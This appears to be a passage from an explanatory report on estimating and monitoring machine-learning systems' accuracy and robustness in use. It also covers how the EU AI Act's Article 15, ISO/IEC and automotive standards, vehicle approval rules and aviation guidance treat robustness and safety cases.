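Some methods try to estimate a system's accuracy in use from its outputs alone. Average thresholded confidence uses a labelled test set to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of answers above it equals the share that are correct. For example, if 90% of the test answers are correct and 90% have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 80% of the answers in use are above that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

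Another method is to measure how often models disagree. If two classifiers disagree on 20% of pictures, at least one is wrong on each of those pictures, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that where accuracy on the line holds, meaning that models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, agreement between models often follows the same line, which an owner can fit without labels. The method underestimates the error rate when models trained on similar data make the same mistakes.

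A model's confidence is an unreliable sign of error when something in the input suggests a wrong answer. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked 30 open vision-language models whether an object was present in pictures with overlaid text saying it was absent. The misled models still had a mean confidence of 86%, compared with 94% on clean pictures. In the worst case, choosing a model by its estimated accuracy gave an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the best model's.

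Drift tests compare recent inputs with old ones, for example by brightness or sentence length, without using the outputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the shares of old and new inputs that fall below the same value. With 100 inputs on each side, the gap must reach about 19 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With a million on each side, 0.2 points is enough. A small clinic may therefore miss a serious change, while a large website gets constant alarms about harmless ones. Tests on inputs alone cannot detect concept shift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs stay the same.

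Human labels remain the most dependable check. If a person marks a random sample of 400 outputs and finds 90% correct, the system's true accuracy is probably within three percentage points of that. The sample must be random rather than drawn from user reports, because users report only the errors they notice.

### What to do after an alarm

Other software can respond to a model's failure only if it receives a signal. Abdelkader and colleagues propose that models return status codes as web servers do, with 200 for a normal result and 500 for an invalid input or a suspected attack. The reliability of these codes depends on how well the system detects invalid inputs and attacks.

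The right response to a suspected failure depends on the task. A translation system can flag a doubtful sentence and show the original beside it. A voice assistant can ask "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" An image classifier in a clinic can refer the picture to a doctor, if enough doctors are available. A question-answering system can decline to answer, though language models differ widely in how often they do so.

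These tasks can also tolerate some needless alarms. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs wrongly flags about ten sentences in a familiar 200-sentence document, and a translator can check them in a few minutes. In a car whose camera takes ten pictures a second, the same detector would raise a needless alarm every two seconds on average. The car therefore needs either a much more tolerant threshold, which misses more unfamiliar scenes, or a rule that waits for several alarms in a row, which delays the response. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, reports that most detectors are for classifying whole images and very few are for locating objects, so developers of systems that locate objects also have fewer detectors to choose from.

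A car that detects a failure cannot just decline to answer, because it is still moving. At 72 km/h, with the braking of 4 m/s² used earlier, it needs five seconds and 50 metres to stop, and it has to steer and avoid other vehicles during that time. Stopping in a freeway lane or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than driving on slowly. The car therefore needs a backup, such as a second set of sensors with its own computer and brake control, that can get it to a safe place without relying on the part that failed.

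## What do laws and standards ask developers to show?

Most laws and standards ask developers to choose suitable tests, run them and document the results, but few set a minimum score. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many kinds of system, while cars and aircraft have their own rules.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The Act's main technical requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and keep it throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, for example with poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

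Fog therefore falls under robustness, while adversarial examples fall under cybersecurity. Researchers usually call both robustness. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a product that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but this route does not cover fog.

Article 15 of the Act sets no metric or threshold. Other articles leave the choice to the developer, who must set both before testing and state the tested levels of accuracy and robustness in the instructions for use. For example, the maker of a skin classifier might decide that it should detect 95% of melanomas in badly lit pictures. An authority can object that 95% is too low, but it can't cite a required figure from the Act.

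Whether Article 15 applies depends more on how a system is used than on its technology. The high-risk uses listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* include biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. Article 15 also covers some regulated products, such as medical devices, if they need an outside assessment.

| System | Article 15 applies | Article 15 does not apply |
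|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Detecting melanoma, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Sorting holiday photographs |
| Speech recogniser | Part of a system that scores job interviews | Dictating letters |
| Question answering | Helping a judge interpret the law | Answering general questions |
| Translation | Part of a system that assesses asylum claims | Translating menus |
| Self-driving | No direct application | Vehicle law applies instead |

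The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a decision, and its recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example. A translation system that drops a "not" from an asylum seeker's statement could therefore not be subject to Article 15, even though an official relies on the result.

Cars and aircraft are among the products that remain mostly outside the Act. According to the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the laws for these products are expected to adopt requirements corresponding to Article 15 "in due course", with no date given.

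### New dates and missing standards

Article 15 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

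Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore sell an interview-scoring system in November 2027 and never have to comply with Article 15, as long as it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For other systems, coverage will depend largely on whether retraining a network counts as a significant design change.

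The delay happened partly because the supporting standards were late. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, which is one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was available, on quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so it does not settle how to measure a classifier's robustness.

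The standard on accuracy and robustness is further behind. In February 2026 a draft numbered prEN 18229-2 was about to go to the Commission, before any public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, used that number for a draft on transparency. It listed drafts on cybersecurity and on evaluating computer vision, but none devoted to accuracy and robustness.

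To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive enquiry vote could skip the final vote, and that comments would wait for the next version. So an objection to a robustness test could go unanswered until after the standard was in use. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

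### The international standard for neural networks

The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, focuses on formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, was under final ballot until April 2026.

Part 2 describes what a formal method can establish over a bounded set of inputs. It can show whether the output stays stable, how sensitive it is to changes, and whether the network relies on relevant parts of the input. If the network controls a system, the method can also show which states that system can reach. Part 2 explains how to use such methods from design through operation. It doesn't require anyone to prove a property, and it sets no minimum size for the region a proof must cover.

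In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert report that Part 1 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. Ben Braiek and Khomh's research definition is easier to test because it specifies a domain of changes and a permitted loss of performance.

Awadid and Robert describe a procedure from the French research programme Confiance.ai that is closer to the research definition. The developer first states the largest acceptable deviation for a given strength of perturbation, then perturbs the test data and compares the results with those on clean data. If the deviation is slightly too large, the developer can weaken the perturbation until the model passes.

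Suppose a requirement allows a classifier to lose at most three points of accuracy at blur level 4. In testing, the classifier loses 2.1 points at level 3 and 3.4 at level 4. It stays within that limit at level 3 but fails the requirement. Either the developer must improve the classifier or the owner must keep it from being used on images with level 4 blur.

Awadid and Robert leave formal evaluation out of this procedure because it may be infeasible for a model that is too complex or lacks a formal specification.

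### Four standards for one missed cyclist

Four standards divide up the safety of automated cars. They can be told apart by asking why a car failed to detect a cyclist.

| What went wrong | Standard |
|---|---|
| A memory chip failed and corrupted the picture | ISO 26262 |
| Every part worked, but low sun blinded the camera | ISO 21448 |
| The training data had too few cyclists at dusk | ISO/PAS 8800 |
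| The company had no sound argument that it had dealt with such problems | UL 4600 |

ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. For the highest grade, the target for random hardware failures is below $10^{-8}$ per hour. No such target exists for a network's errors, because a network can misread an image taken in low sun without malfunctioning.

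ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, including hazards from foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to fix the known hazards and search for unknown ones. The standard leaves developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and to justify that decision.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to components that use AI and adds requirements for training data, testing and monitoring. The overlap with ISO 21448 is deliberate, because gaps in training data often cause hazards that ISO 21448 would also cover.

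UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the complete driverless product, including maintenance and remote staff. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address but doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

### A fragment of a safety case

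Suppose a company allows its car to drive only on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, and never in snow. With a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the car needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. One branch of its safety case might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops for a pedestrian who stands in its lane and is visible from 35 metres |
| Argument | It stops in time if the detector finds the pedestrian at least 31 metres away and the brakes then perform as assumed |
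| Evidence on detection | No late detections in 30,000 varied encounters, so the rate is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
| Evidence on braking | Track tests on wet roads, with worn tyres and a full load |
| Assumption | The car recognises snow and stops driving before it affects the brakes or cameras |

A reviewer would look for weaknesses in each step of the argument. If most of the 30,000 encounters took place at the same few crossings in daylight, they would support a much weaker claim. Even a rate of one late detection in 10,000 encounters may be too high. A fleet that meets 1,000 such pedestrians a day could have a late detection every ten days, so the company would need evidence that a second sensor or hard braking keeps most late detections from causing collisions.

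A formal proof could also support a small part of this case. A proof that the detector's output holds when every pixel value changes by one step would support a claim about slight sensor noise, but not one about low sun. When the company installs a new detector, the old evidence on detection no longer applies, but the brake tests may still be valid.

### Who has to approve the car?

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in a lane on motorways. It first applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and later up to 130 km/h. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft covering automated driving in general and sent it to a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports from vehicles in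 use.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are unusual in including a numerical criterion, an indicative $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though the manufacturer may justify another. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does better would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 25 km/h, that is 750 million kilometres, or about 466 million miles, well above Waymo's driverless total by June 2026. A manufacturer therefore cannot drive enough before approval to show that it meets the criterion, and has to argue this from simulation and other evidence.

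The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but include no test of how well software drives. If a design does not meet a standard, for example because it has no steering wheel, the manufacturer can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Otherwise, the federal agency acts after vehicles are on sale, through investigations and recalls.

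California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. To get a deployment permit, a manufacturer must certify that it is satisfied, based on its own tests, that the vehicles are safe. The department can also restrict a permit later, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

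In 2025 the department proposed a revision that would require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for light vehicles. This threshold is clear, but it is a weak test of safety, because a car with ten times the human rate of injury crashes on city streets would still have a 47% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

### What aviation asks for

Aviation has the strictest verification requirements. For large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the plane must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through test flights would take three billion hours without such a failure, so developers must rely on analysis, backup systems and strict control of how they build the software.

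For the most critical conventional software, developers trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and back again. They also show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision in the code. These methods work poorly for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights. A test on a single picture can run every line of the program without showing whether the network will process the next picture correctly.

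The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed a process called learning assurance and described it in a 2024 concept paper. The applicant defines the network's operating conditions, shows that the data cover them, and gives evidence that performance will carry over to new inputs. The applicant must also examine the stability of the trained model, then verify it again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a computer that rounds numbers.

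EASA has studied formal methods as one way to provide this evidence, but the paper does not require a complete proof of every network. It is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. The 2026 amendments also changed aviation law so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

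EASA's paper sets no minimum accuracy for a network either. The applicant derives one from the harm an error could cause and how the rest of the aircraft would respond. A network whose errors a pilot can easily catch may therefore be allowed a much higher error rate than one that nobody checks.

### Should the law set a number?

One argument for leaving numbers out is that no single threshold suits both a tool that ranks job applicants and one that detects tumours. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for adjusting robustness measures to the risk in each case. A fixed score would also become outdated as systems improve, and developers would tune their systems to the test, as seems to have happened with some speech benchmarks.

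The same freedom creates uncertainty for developers. The appliedAI Institute complains in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define these terms. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions. A small company cannot know in advance whether an assessor will expect adversarial testing or accept 60% robust accuracy, and it has less money than a large company for extra tests and legal advice.

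The lack of a common measurement seems to be a bigger problem than the lack of a pass mark. Accuracy on altered images depends heavily on who chooses the alterations, so developers can report whichever figure looks best. A standard could require developers to report the perturbations, the attack and the number of test cases in one agreed form, but let the acceptable score vary by use. Article 15 is a step towards this, but it only requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
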